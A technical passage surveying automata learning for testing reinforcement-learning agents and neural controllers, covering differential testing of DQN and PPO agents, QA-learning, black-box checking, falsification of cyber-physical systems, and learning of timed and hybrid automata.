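A restricted choice of actions also makes the states harder to identify. According to *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025), most states in the tree then remain indistinguishable, and ordinary merging becomes error-prone. The paper proposes first merging the pair of states whose merger removes the most other states while keeping the automaton deterministic. This requires more evidence for each merger but does not recover unrecorded outcomes.

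### Collecting the missing runs

The easiest remedy is to mix some random actions into the agent's behaviour. Lunar Lander has four actions. If the agent picks one at random 10% of the time, each action has at least a 2.5% chance at every step. If a situation occurs once per episode, 2,500 episodes then give about 62 attempts instead of five.

This works less well for situations that the agent reaches only after several mistakes in a row, because five particular deviations in succession occur about once in 100 million attempts. Following the agent up to a random step and then switching to a different policy for the rest of the episode would help more. Recordings from the agent's training are also useful, since they include mistakes it no longer makes.

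If the simulator can save its state, one can restart it just before the decision of interest and repeat the action there. Estimating a crash probability of 30% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 attempts. The restarts should use many recorded states from the cluster, chosen without regard to what happened next. Restarting only from states that preceded a crash would make the estimate for the whole cluster too high.

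*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a method for finding situations worth restarting from. It searches for a sequence of actions that completes the task and records where the search had to backtrack. The tests then start the agent near these points. Tappler et al. also generate varied action sequences by random mutation to bring the agent into unfamiliar states. They demonstrated both methods on agents that play Super Mario Bros.

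More data won't fill every gap, so it makes sense to keep the uncertainty in the model. Muškardin describes a method by Suilen and colleagues that learns an interval for each transition probability instead of a single estimate. If an action caused no crashes in five attempts, such a model could give its crash risk as 0 to 45%. A pessimistic analysis would use the 45% and classify the action as risky, while the ordinary model would put the risk at zero.

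### Comparing two agents from the same situations

A model with unreliable probabilities can still be good at bringing an agent into a chosen situation. The 2024 version of *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* uses this ability for differential testing, which usually means giving two programs the same input and comparing their outputs. In this case, two agents are taken to the same cluster and compared by how often they fail from there. The comparison doesn't require deciding what the correct behaviour would be, and it accounts for clusters from which any agent would often fail.

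The test has four steps:

1. Rank the clusters by importance. The importance of a state s is maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is an agent's estimate of the future reward after action a. It is high when the choice of action matters a lot. A cluster's importance is the sum over all visits to it in 1,000 episodes.
2. For each of the ten most important clusters, fine-tune the CASTLE model with this cluster as the goal, using at most six rounds of 100 episodes.
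3. Follow the resulting policy until it reaches the cluster, then let one of the agents take over. The agent passes if it completes the task. If the episode ends before the cluster is reached, the run doesn't count.
4. Alternate between the two agents until Fisher's exact test finds a significant difference at the 5% level, or until 8,000 runs are over.

Muškardin compared publicly available agents trained with two common algorithms, DQN and PPO. In Lunar Lander their average rewards were almost the same, 280 for DQN and 283 for PPO, but their failure rates differed significantly in eight of the ten clusters, and PPO failed more often in all eight. In Cartpole both agents had a perfect reward of 200, but their failure rates differed significantly in six of the ten clusters, and DQN failed more often in all six.

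The individual significance results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the procedure checks for significance after every run and stops at the first positive result. Even ten evenly spaced checks raise a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% to about 19%. The direction of the differences is better evidence. If the agents were equally good, false alarms should favour each about half the time. Assuming that the clusters are independent, the probability of all the differences pointing the same way would then be 0.8% for the eight and 3% for the six.

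Every failure in these tests happened in the real environment, so the findings don't depend on the model's probabilities. But the results aren't failure rates for normal use. Muškardin checked that both agents reach all the clusters on their own, but a cluster contains many states, and the test policy may enter it at a speed or angle that an agent would avoid. In Lunar Lander, a timeout also counts as a failure. The tests used one trained network per algorithm, so the results are weak evidence about DQN and PPO in general.

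Other research supports using learned models to choose tests. *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* (Tappler and Lorber, 2024) uses a learned MDP to select test cases for a Super Mario agent. Careful selection found more failures, although it did not activate especially many of the network's neurons, a common measure of how thorough a test is. An agent may fail because of a flaw in the agent or because the task was impossible from the start. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Anand, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for telling these two cases apart.

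Differential testing also works without an automaton. Delta, a method from *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026), first searches for starting states from which the agent fails catastrophically, and records everything the agent does. It then trains a second agent, the challenger, on these recordings alone. If the challenger earns more reward from the same starting state, the original agent's behaviour was not optimal. In five environments, Delta found an average of 2,518 such cases per environment.

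He and colleagues also argue that if the challenger never does better, this shows that the original agent is near-optimal. That doesn't follow, because the challenger has learned only from actions the original agent took, so it has the same blind spots. The recordings could be useful for state merging, since the search deliberately pushes the agent into rarely visited situations.

### When observations hide the state

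So far, the agent could see the full state of the environment, and the clustering hid part of it. Often, the agent itself can observe only part of the state. In one of Muškardin's examples, a robot knows which room it is in but not where in the room, so nine positions share one observation. Such an environment is a partially observable MDP rather than a deterministic labelled MDP, because one action can lead to different states that give the same observation.

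One can turn a partially observable MDP into a deterministic labelled MDP by using beliefs as states. For example, a drinks machine might beep after a coin and then be in tea mode with probability 0.2 and in coffee mode otherwise. Every further coin switches it from tea to coffee mode with probability 0.8, and it never switches back. After one, two, three and four coins, the probability of tea mode is 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 and 0.0016. Each number of coins gives a new belief, so the exact model has infinitely many states.

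IOALERGIA always returns a finite approximation. With a = 0.05, separating the beliefs after one and two coins takes about 290 button presses after each number of coins. For two and three coins it takes about 7,200, and for three and four about 180,000. The learned model therefore stops distinguishing beliefs after a few coins. This has little effect when the goal is to get a drink, but it would matter if the rare outcome were an accident.

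Muškardin uses these approximate models as a memory for reinforcement learning. The method, QA-learning, combines IOALERGIA with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected future reward for each state and action. While the agent acts, the program follows its trace through the learned MDP. Each row of the table represents an observation and a model state, such as "room 1, state 3", plus a flag for whether the trace has left the model. Every 1,000 episodes, the program learns a new MDP from all traces so far and recomputes the table by replaying them. After a fixed number of episodes, usually 10,000, it freezes the MDP and updates only the table.

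Muškardin compared QA-learning with deep reinforcement learning agents that had one of two kinds of memory. Some received the last five observations, in some cases with the actions as well, and others used an LSTM. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal for the best agent of each kind:

| Environment | Optimal | QA-learning | Last five observations | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office with four rooms | 12 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
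| Office with ambiguous rooms | 12 | 18 | 12 | goal not reached |
| Gravity | 18 | 18 | 75 | 75 |
| Thin maze | 20 | 32 | goal not reached | goal not reached |

In the gravity environment, until the agent reaches a switch, each step has a 50% chance of pulling it down. QA-learning learned to go to the switch first. The other agents kept moving up and reached the goal in half of the test episodes. The learned MDPs had only 15 to 28 states. Each figure in the table comes from the best of several training runs, so it shows what a method can achieve but not how reliably.

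QA-learning finds an optimal policy in the limit if there are finitely many beliefs and every action always has a positive probability of being chosen. It requires discrete observations and actions. Muškardin suggests that feature extraction could extend it to larger environments but didn't test this.

*Reinforcement Learning in RDPs by Combining Deep RL with Automata Learning* (2023) first trains a recurrent policy, then extracts an automaton from it and uses the recorded data to turn the automaton into an MDP. Solving this MDP gives a finite policy that people can read. The automaton makes explicit what the network learned to remember. This approach may scale better than learning an automaton from scratch.

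### Latent world models and large simulators

No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply ALERGIA-style merging to the internal states of a large learned world model or to a simulator that generates video. But several recent papers solve parts of the problem.

The method in *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) comes closest to state merging. It recovers hidden states from recorded observations one time step at a time. For each state it has already found, it clusters the observations that follow, then merges two clusters if it cannot tell their observations apart. If the data contains a bounded number of errors, the number of misclassified trajectories grows only linearly with episode length.

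Other researchers replace state merging with neural networks or with queries. *LATMOS* (2025) trains a network whose internal state acts as the automaton's state, and compares the network with ALERGIA on sequences from three known automata. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) extends L* to learn a state machine from a robot's camera images and movements. The state machine serves as a high-level controller, and a neural network corrects the details of each movement.

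The amount of data is another obstacle, because a prefix tree for a large simulator may not fit in memory. *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (2026) presents a merging algorithm that processes traces as they arrive and can correct earlier mistakes. The algorithm learns probabilistic automata without inputs, so it would need changes to handle simulators that receive actions.

*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) may be the most relevant alternative for safety. It compresses the state with a neural network, as CASTLE does with LDA, and builds a finite model of the compressed states. It bounds the error of the learned dynamics and includes every transition possible within these bounds, instead of merging states that look alike in the data. The finite model may contain behaviour that the system never shows, but under the method's assumptions, a property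 verified on the model also holds for the system.

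## Checking a neural controller while learning it

To find out whether a controller can break a particular safety requirement, one often doesn't need a complete model of it. In 1999 Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed checking the requirement on every hypothesis during learning, instead of only on the last one. They called this black-box checking. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, describe it as a loop:

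1. The learner asks output queries until it can build a hypothesis.
2. A model checker searches the hypothesis for a violation of the requirement.
3. If it finds one, the program replays the same inputs on the real system. If the outputs match the prediction, the system has a real fault. If they differ, the violation is spurious, and the learner uses the trace as a counterexample to refine the hypothesis.
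4. If the model checker finds no violation, the program searches for a counterexample in the usual way, for example with random tests. If it finds one, the loop continues with a refined hypothesis. Otherwise, it ends and reports that it found no violation.

A spurious violation is useful because it yields a counterexample after a single run, whereas a random search may need thousands.

### A small braking controller

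Suppose a recurrent network receives one sensor reading per step, n (obstacle near) or c (clear), and outputs "brake" or "off". One or two near readings may be sensor errors, so the network should start braking on the third consecutive n and continue until the next c. Under the slightly looser safety requirement, it must brake from the fourth consecutive n on. Suppose also that every training episode contained only one obstacle and the network learned to brake only once. After it has braked and then received a c, it outputs "off" forever.

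Black-box checking with L* could find this fault as follows:

| States in the hypothesis | Result of the model check | Next run on the network | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always off) | Violation: nnnn | Brakes on the third and fourth n | Spurious, so the learner refines |
| 3 (brakes as intended) | No violation | Random search finds nnncnnn, where the network doesn't brake on the last n | The learner refines |
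| 5 | Violation: nnncnnnn | Doesn't brake on any of the last four n | Real fault |

The first hypothesis has one state because the network outputs "off" after a single n or c. The spurious violation gives the learner the suffix nn, as the counterexample hhh did for the heater, and the next hypothesis is the controller the designers intended.

The random search next finds the sequence nnncnnn, which shows that the network behaves differently after an emergency. The sequence doesn't break the requirement, because it never has more than three n in a row. The learner adds the suffix cnnn and finds two more states, one for having braked and one in which the network never brakes again. The model checker then only has to follow the transitions to find four n in a row without braking, and one run on the network confirms it.

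In this example, the random search could easily have found the violation on its own, since it takes only one more n. Suppose instead that braking were required only from the tenth consecutive n on. A random run would then need ten n in a row after the first emergency, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 at any given point. The model checker would still find the violation in the same five-state hypothesis.

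### Why a violation is stronger evidence than a pass

A violation that the network reproduces is real even if the hypothesis was inaccurate or the learning software had bugs, because anyone with the network can repeat the eight inputs and see that it doesn't brake.

This certainty covers only the system the program ran, with the same starting state and the concrete inputs the mapper chose. If the program ran the network alone, the physics of the car might make the sequence of readings impossible. Running the network with a driving simulator would show whether the sequence can occur in the simulator, but not whether it can occur on a road.

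A pass depends on how thorough the search for counterexamples is. If the random search had missed nnncnnn, the loop would have ended with the three-state hypothesis and reported no violation. The original method ends with a complete test suite, so a pass is a proof if the system has no more states than the user assumed. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) notes that this assumption fails for most systems with continuous dynamics and uses the method only for testing. Neural networks have the same problem because nobody knows a usable bound on their number of states. A separate random sample can still give an upper limit on how often violations occur under a given distribution.

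The asymmetry is also the reason for restricting the method to safety properties, which a finite run is enough to violate.

### How many queries the loop saves

Although the idea dates from 1999, most researchers who combined learning with model checking still checked only the final model. Pellen and colleagues made the first systematic comparison. They used 77 Mealy machines that earlier projects had learned from real software: implementations of Bluetooth and the security protocols SSH and DTLS, and 30 industrial controllers from the RERS 2019 challenge, a verification competition. None of these systems is neural. The machines had 210 states on average and violated 310 of the requirements in total. Each experiment used the learner L# and 50 random seeds.

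For 118 of the 310 violations, the learner could also learn the full model, so the two approaches can be compared directly. On average, black-box checking found a violation with 3% of the queries needed when the model checker ran only on the full model. The mean number of queries fell from 251,733 to 4,047. At five seconds per simulator run, this cuts the time from about two weeks to less than six hours. In the worst case, black-box checking needed 53% of the queries.

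When the requirements held, black-box checking needed almost as many queries as full learning, because it then has to learn the whole model too. On the 43 fully learned models that satisfied at least one requirement, it needed 99% as many queries in total before it could stop. A pass would take even more queries with a neural network. Pellen and colleagues could stop as soon as a hypothesis was right because they knew the correct models, whereas the search on a neural network would have to continue until it reached some arbitrary limit.

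The method also found violations in systems that were too large to learn completely. One RERS controller has 3,966 states and violates at least five of its 17 requirements. The method found these five using hypotheses with an average of 14 states. Across all systems, the hypotheses that revealed a violation had 17 states on average. This is encouraging for neural networks, since many have no complete model of a manageable size.

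Pellen and colleagues report finding 96% of the violations in the RERS benchmarks, but this figure apparently counts every violation found by at least one of the 50 runs. On average, a single run found 278 of the 310 violations across all benchmarks. All the misses were in RERS, so a single run found only about 82% of the 182 violations there. Someone testing a network should therefore repeat the process with several seeds. The RERS requirements are also artificial, because a program generated them from the models.

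### Monitoring every run

In the basic loop, the learner may come across a violation by chance and use the trace only to refine its hypothesis. A runtime monitor prevents this by checking the outputs of every run against the requirement, including runs made only to fill a table or test a hypothesis.

With the monitor, Pellen and colleagues needed on average 79% as many queries per violation. But the mean number of queries fell by only 2%, from 279,200 to 274,860, so the monitor mostly helped with violations that were already easy to find. In some cases it increased the number of queries by up to 25%, which can happen because the program stops checking a requirement once it finds a violation, and so can no longer use spurious violations of that requirement to improve the hypothesis.

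A monitor is still worth using with a neural network. The program has already computed the outputs, so checking them takes very little extra time. Even model-checking the hypotheses took only 9% of the running time in these experiments.

### Testing without a learned model

Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with a simpler method that derives tests directly from the requirements. The simpler method picks random inputs, avoids repeating sequences, and stops when an output breaks a requirement. Black-box checking found all 48 violations with every seed. With ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed, the simpler method found 32, and only 17 of those with every seed. For the 32 violations that both methods found, the simpler method used a mean of 127,137 inputs and black-box checking used 1,212.

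The comparison favours black-box checking, because Pellen and colleagues chose violations that it finds with low or moderate effort. Still, there is good reason to expect black-box checking to have an advantage. The braking requirement does not cover braking and then releasing the brake, so tests derived from it do not specifically target this sequence, whereas a learned hypothesis contains the new state and a path to it.

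### Robustness: how close a run comes to a violation

For a controller with continuous outputs, the program can also measure how narrowly a run satisfied the requirement. Signal temporal logic describes requirements on real-valued signals over time, and its robustness ρ measures the margin. The main rules are:

- ρ(v < c) = c − v at the current time step.
- ρ(φ or ψ) = max(ρ(φ), ρ(ψ)).
- ρ(always φ) is the smallest value of ρ(φ) over all time steps.

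A run satisfies the requirement if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. For example, a requirement might be "the speed stays below 100 for the first 26 seconds, or it is above 75 at second 28". If a car peaks at 96 in the first 26 seconds and is at 70 at second 28, the margins are 4 and −5, and the robustness is the larger of the two, 4. To violate the requirement, the car has to exceed 100 and then brake to 75 or less almost immediately.

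Optimisation-based falsification looks for violations by changing the inputs to reduce robustness. It usually starts again for every requirement and keeps no model of the system. Waga's tool FalCAuN combines it with black-box checking. If the hypothesis satisfies the requirement, any input sequence that makes the system violate the requirement is also a counterexample to the hypothesis. FalCAuN therefore searches for counterexamples among inputs with low robustness. One version uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 150 input sequences, recombines and mutates them, and favours those with the lowest robustness.

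Waga tested FalCAuN on a standard simulation of an automatic gearbox, which contains no neural network. The inputs are throttle and brake, and the outputs are speed, engine speed and gear. The learner used four input symbols, with throttle and brake each either at zero or at maximum, and sequences of 30 inputs. The table compares it with Breach, an established optimisation tool, and with plain random sampling. It gives the average number of requirements for which each method found a violation in ten runs:

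| Requirement (number of variants) | Random sampling | Breach | Learning with random search | Learning with genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below a limit (9) | 5.7 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Speed is above a limit in third gear (5) | 0 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Speed leaves a given range in time (8) | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Speed is low at first or high later (9) | 0.6 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
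| Engine speed doesn't drop suddenly (6) | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gear stays engaged after a shift (12) | 0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Over the 49 requirements, the genetic search found 46.8 violations on average, and Breach found 33.6. But learning with a random search found 45.8, so most of the advantage over Breach came from learning and model checking, and very little came from robustness. The genetic search mainly made the results more consistent.

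The comparison is not entirely fair to Breach. FalCAuN had four hours for each set of requirements, while Breach had 15 minutes for each requirement. For the fourth and fifth sets in the table, FalCAuN took 163 and 134 minutes on average, more than Breach's total limits of 135 and 90 minutes. FalCAuN also searched only extreme inputs, which suit this gearbox, while Breach searched the full range. The gear requirement may be easier to violate than intended because, as printed, every shift into the gear violates it.

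Breach is weak on some of these requirements because its optimisation needs small changes in the input to cause gradual changes in robustness. If a requirement applies only in third gear, the robustness may not change until the car shifts into third. A learned automaton can represent the gears as separate states, and a search can then find a path between them.

### Reusing the automaton for other requirements

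Learning is particularly useful when there are many requirements, because they can all share one hypothesis. In another experiment, Waga increased the number of similar requirements from 2 to 18. Breach's time rose from 3 to 12 minutes, while FalCAuN with the genetic search stayed between 3 and 4 minutes. With 36 requirements, Breach took 36 minutes and FalCAuN took 8.

However, an automaton from such a search may be inaccurate in places the search didn't cover. Waga took ten automata that FalCAuN had learned with the 36 requirements and checked four new requirements on them without further learning. The model checker predicted 34 violations, but only five occurred when replayed in the gearbox simulation, so 85% of the predictions were wrong. For three of the four requirements, all the predicted violations were spurious. The automata were still roughly right, since most of the runs came close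 to a violation, with an average speed margin of about 1 to 4.

The automaton can also miss a violation that the neural controller commits. This error is more dangerous, and replaying can't reveal it. If the automaton passes a new requirement, the program should therefore search for counterexamples again, targeting that requirement.

### Using stricter requirements to find counterexamples

When a hypothesis passes the check, the program normally begins a slow search. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2021) first checks the hypothesis against stricter versions of the requirement, made by rewriting its formula. For example, "A or B" becomes "A and B", and "within ten steps" becomes "within five steps". Any run that satisfies a stricter version also satisfies the original.

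If the hypothesis violates a stricter version, the program replays the trace on the system. There are two possible outcomes:

- The system satisfies the stricter version. The hypothesis was then wrong, and the learner has a counterexample after a single run.
- The system violates the stricter version too. This is not a fault, because nobody required the stricter version. The program discards it and tries another, or goes on to the normal search.

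A stricter requirement for the braking controller could be that it brakes from the second consecutive n on. Both the three-state hypothesis and the network violate this on the input nn, so the run provides no new information. The method helps only if the hypothesis violates the stricter requirement on an input where it differs from the network.

Shijubo and colleagues tested this on the same gearbox simulation, again without a neural network, using five requirements and 50 runs for each. The average time to find a violation was 66% shorter than with FalCAuN for one requirement (2.5 minutes instead of 7.5), about 30% shorter for two others, and only 5% shorter for the last two. On the hardest requirement, 5 runs found no violation within four hours, compared with 13 for FalCAuN.

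The requirement with the largest gain was one of the easier ones, and its formula contained an "until", which the program could strengthen in four ways. One of the two requirements with a 5% gain was already easy, so the extra model checks used up most of the time saved. For the other, most stricter versions could be violated only if two conditions failed at almost the same time, which was itself difficult.

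### Systems with random outputs

If a system draws its outputs at random, a single run can show that a crash is possible but not how likely it is. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023), in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, therefore look for the strategy, a rule for choosing inputs, that makes a given event most likely. The event can be a crash, or a goal that the user wants a robot to reach. Their method, ProbBBC, repeats these steps:

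1. Learn an MDP with the extension of L* by Tappler and colleagues.
2. Use a probabilistic model checker to compute the strategy with the highest probability of the event, and that probability.
3. Run this strategy many times on the real system. The program follows each run in the learned MDP, because the strategy depends on the current state and the system's own state is hidden.
4. Compare the observed frequency with the predicted probability, using a t-test.
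5. If they differ significantly, look for the shortest recorded trace after which some output occurs much more or less often than the MDP predicts. The learner uses this trace to refine the MDP.
6. If there is no significant difference, or no such trace, compare the MDP and the system on random inputs.

Suppose the MDP predicts a crash in 10% of runs, and 650 of 5,000 runs end in one. The observed frequency is 13%, with a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, so the MDP is almost certainly wrong. The number of runs N needed to estimate the probability to within ε, with a failure probability of at most δ, is

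N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, this gives 4,612 runs. Shijubo and colleagues used 5,000 in most of their experiments. This is too few to reliably detect very rare events. If the strategy causes a crash once in 10,000 runs on average, there is a 61% chance that 5,000 runs contain no crash.

They tested ProbBBC on communication protocols, a slot machine and simulated robots on a grid, none of which contains a neural network. The table gives the highest probability of the event that each method achieved, averaged over 20 runs. The version without strategy runs omits steps 3 to 5. The last column is an earlier method by Aichernig and Tappler, which learns passively from runs that mostly follow the best strategy so far:

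| System and event | True maximum | ProbBBC | Without strategy runs | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQTT server crashes | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
| TCP server crashes | 0.771 | 0.768 | 0.019 | 0.771 |
| Slot machine pays the main prize | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.030 | 0.480 |
| Two processes reach agreement | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.113 | 0.218 |
| Robot reaches the goal, 35 states | 0.618 | 0.617 | 0.616 | 0.569 |
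| Robot reaches the goal, 72 states | 0.671 | 0.672 | 0.100 | 0.068 |

All the events have a time limit, such as 17 steps for the two servers. Without running the strategies on the TCP server, an analyst would have concluded that even the worst sequence of messages crashes it only 2% of the time, when the true figure is 77%. The earlier method did well on the servers but often got stuck on the larger grid, because it kept following its first reasonable strategy.

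Here too, a violation is stronger evidence than a pass. If a strategy causes a crash in 77% of 5,000 fresh runs, the worst-case crash probability is at least about 75%, whatever errors the learned MDP contains. But a low crash rate may only mean that ProbBBC hasn't found the worst strategy. ProbBBC is certain to find it in the limit if the system is a finite deterministic labelled MDP and the random tests keep covering all of it. Like IOALERGIA's guarantee, this gives no bound after a finite number of runs.

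ProbBBC also needs a lot of data, between 1.2 and 15 million steps on each system in the table. On random grids with 196 states, it took about 3.5 hours on average to find a nearly optimal strategy. The time grew roughly with the number of states to the power of 3.4, so doubling the number of states multiplies the time by about ten.

### Applying the loop to neural controllers

As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a systematic evaluation of black-box checking on neural controllers, although suitable test systems have existed for years. The standard models in the *2019 ARCH.Category Report Falsification* (2019), which covers a yearly competition between falsification tools, include a neural-network controller as well as the gearbox.

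In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) instead test neural controllers by searching directly for a run that violates the requirement. They treat the controller as a black box and try to use as few simulations as possible. Their method needs no finite alphabet and places no restrictions on the controller. They note that violations are especially hard to find when the controller is well trained.

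A neural network can also replace the learned automaton. FlexiFal, a tool from *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), can train a network to imitate the system and then use it to look for violations. Such a network can handle continuous inputs without a mapper, but it is harder to search exhaustively than a small automaton and doesn't show which states lead to the violation.

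The choice between learning an automaton and searching directly for faults probably depends on the kind of fault. If small changes in the inputs make a collision gradually more likely, direct search by optimisation is the obvious first choice, and an automaton with coarse bins might hide the problem. Learning an automaton is more promising if the fault depends on what happened earlier, as in the braking controller, or if there are many requirements to check.

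It is doubtful whether the 3% figure carries over to neural networks. The protocols and industrial controllers were exact finite machines, so every refinement brought the hypothesis closer to a complete model. A network that generalises badly can keep producing new states, most of them irrelevant to the requirement. Exposing each spurious violation still takes only one run, but refining the hypothesis can take many more runs, as it did for Weiss and colleagues with badly trained networks.

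A coarse output alphabet can reduce this problem. If the mapper distinguishes only braking from not braking, the learner ignores irregularities in the exact brake pressure. It also makes sense to run an optimiser briefly first and give the learner any violations and near-violations it finds as starting examples. The learner then begins with the situations that matter for the requirement, and the model checker can look for other ways to reach them.

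## Adding time and continuous dynamics

Suppose a heater simulator should output an alarm after ten seconds of continuous heating. If the simulator runs in steps of a tenth of a second, a Mealy machine needs about 100 states to count them, and halving the step doubles that number. Another independent deadline of the same length can multiply the number of states by about 100. Longer time steps keep the machine small but record the time of the alarm less precisely. Temperature causes a similar problem because it drifts between events, and a binned output shows only its range.

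A finite-state model is enough if only the order of events matters. Otherwise, it may be better to learn a model with clocks or differential equations.

### Clocks, guards and jumps

A timed automaton is a finite automaton with a finite set of clocks, which all advance at the same rate. Each transition has a guard and a set of clocks that it resets to zero. The guard compares clocks with whole numbers, as in "c ≥ 3 and c < 10". The heater needs only three locations (off, heating and alarm) and one clock, however short the time step. Switching the heater on resets the clock, and when the clock reaches 10, the automaton moves from heating to alarm.

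A hybrid automaton also has variables that change at other rates. Each of its modes has a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u), where x contains the outputs and u the inputs. A transition has a guard, which is a condition on these variables, and a jump, which may give the outputs new values. *A Passive Online Technique for Learning Hybrid Automata from Input/Output Traces* (Saberi, Faghih and Sobhi Bavil, 2021) gives the example of a thermostat. The temperature follows ẋ = 5 − 0.1x while the heating is on and ẋ = −0.1x while it is off, and the heating switches off above 21 degrees. The temperature doesn't jump, but a bouncing ball's velocity changes sign and decreases in magnitude at each bounce.

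### Splitting transitions by time

State merging can also produce timed models. The simplest have one clock that resets at every event, so a guard limits only the time since the previous event. *Representing Timed Automata and Timing Anomalies of Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2023) describes such guards, which set a minimum and a maximum time for each transition, and lists BUTLA and RTI+ among the state-merging learners.

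The learner has to find the guards as well as the states. It can start with a prefix tree in which every transition allows any delay. If traces continue differently after short delays than after long ones, it splits the transition and gives each part its own subtree. Suppose nothing happens when someone closes a car door after 4, 9, 12 or 28 seconds, but an alarm follows when they take 31, 45 or 60 seconds. The learner then places a guard between 28 and 31 seconds, and any value in that range fits the data. With the Hoeffding test from IOALERGIA and a = 0.05, it would need at least eight traces on each side to justify the split.

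Splits and merges affect each other. In *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026), a merge can create contradictions. The algorithm tries to repair them with further splits and undoes the merge if it can't. *Timed k-Tail* (2017) uses a simpler rule, merging two states if the same event sequences of up to k steps can follow them.

A single clock that every event resets cannot measure a deadline across several events. If someone presses an unrelated button during heating, the ten seconds start again. Event-recording automata avoid this by keeping a separate clock for each kind of event, which measures the time since that event last occurred. The learner can read all the clock values from the trace, so it only has to infer the guards. Even so, Majumdar, Mukherjee and Raskin (2025) proved in *Learning Event-recording Automata Passively* that deciding whether two states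 can merge without contradicting the data is NP-complete. Their program uses a constraint solver for this check.

### Finding the right clock with queries

An active learner can find out which input started a timer by changing when it sends its inputs. *Active Learning of Mealy Machines with Timers* (Bruyère, Garhewal and colleagues, 2024) extends L# to machines whose transitions can start a timer, which produces an output when it runs out. Suppose the learner sends inputs at 0 and 1 seconds and the timer's output comes at 4 seconds. Either the first input started a four-second timer or the second started a three-second one. The learner repeats the run with the second input at 1.1 seconds. If the output now comes at 4.1 seconds, the second input started the timer.

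Bruyère and colleagues call this "wiggling". It works if the learner can always choose delays so that no two timers run out at the same moment. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of states, the number of inputs and the length of the longest counterexample, but factorial in the number of timers.

Timed automata are harder to learn because nothing visible happens when a clock passes a guard. Waga (2023), in *Active Learning of Deterministic Timed Automata with Myhill-Nerode Style Characterization*, presents an algorithm that is not given the number of clocks or when they reset. The usual definition of a state, which groups histories with the same future behavior, produces infinitely many states here. With a guard at one second, waits of 0.3 and 0.4 seconds belong to different states, because after another 0.65 seconds only the longer wait has passed the guard. Any two different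 waits below one second can be separated in the same way.

Waga therefore groups histories that have the same events and whose elapsed times lie between the same whole numbers. Each table cell holds a condition on the elapsed times instead of a yes or no. Two rows match if equating an elapsed time in one with an elapsed time in the other makes their conditions the same. The learner uses these equations to identify the clocks. If it equates "time since the start" in one row with "time since the second press" in another, the second press has reset a clock.

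To fill a cell, the learner tests one example from every possible combination of whole-number intervals. The bound on their number is 15,625 for three delays and about 9.8 million for four. In the worst case, the total number of queries is doubly exponential in the number of clocks. Typical systems need far fewer:

| System | Runs, learner with timers | Equivalence queries | Runs, Waga | Equivalence queries |
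|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi authentication | 57 | 2 | 12,263 | 11 |
| Car alarm | 149 | 3 | 66,067 | 17 |
| Particle counter | 258 | 4 | 245,134 | 23 |
| TCP | 489 | 8 | 11,300 | 15 |
| FDDI network, one station | at most 1,282 | 1 | 118,193 | 8 |

The learner with timers has an easier task because every timeout produces an output. Waga's algorithm learned models that the other program could not handle, such as a version of FDDI with seven clocks, but learning that model took about ten million runs and 50 minutes.

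At 10,000 runs per second, a neural network completes ten million runs in 17 minutes, so that number need not be an obstacle. Equivalence queries are the larger problem. Both programs answered them by comparing the hypothesis with a known model, and Bruyère and colleagues note that they did not yet have a conformance-testing algorithm for timed systems. A random search on a network would have to vary the delays as well as the inputs. A learner that asks few equivalence queries is therefore preferable, even if it needs more runs. On the Wi-Fi protocol, an earlier algorithm for automata with one clock used only 3,453 runs but asked 49 equivalence queries. *A Myhill-Nerode Characterization and Active Learning for One-Clock Timed Automata* (2026) also deals with a single clock.

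Both algorithms also assume that the constants in time limits are whole numbers in some unit. A network trained on a ten-second deadline might trigger the alarm after 9.8 seconds in some situations and 10.3 in others, so the unit would have to be a tenth of a second and the constants would grow from 10 to about 100. For random automata with four locations, four input symbols and constants of up to 20, Waga's algorithm already used about 860,000 runs on average, and two of the ten attempts did not finish within three hours.

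### From trajectories to modes

For hybrid automata, most methods are passive. Gurung, Waga and Suenaga (2023), in *Learning nonlinear hybrid automata from input—output time-series data*, go from recorded trajectories to an automaton in six steps:

1. Cut the trajectories where the dynamics change. At every sample, the program estimates the slope from the preceding samples (u) and again from the following ones (v). It looks for a cut where ‖u − v‖ / (‖u‖ + ‖v‖) exceeds a threshold. For a thermostat that changes from warming by 0.2 degrees per second to cooling by 0.1, this ratio is 0.3/0.3 = 1, the highest possible value.
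2. Group similar segments into modes. Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches two curves in time until they match as well as possible and adds up the remaining distances. Segments belong together if this sum is small and the curves needed little uneven stretching.
3. Fit a differential equation to each mode, by linear regression of the slopes on powers and products of the variables.
4. Add a transition wherever a segment of one mode directly follows a segment of another.
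5. Infer the guard. A support vector machine looks for a boundary between the last sample before each switch and the one before that.
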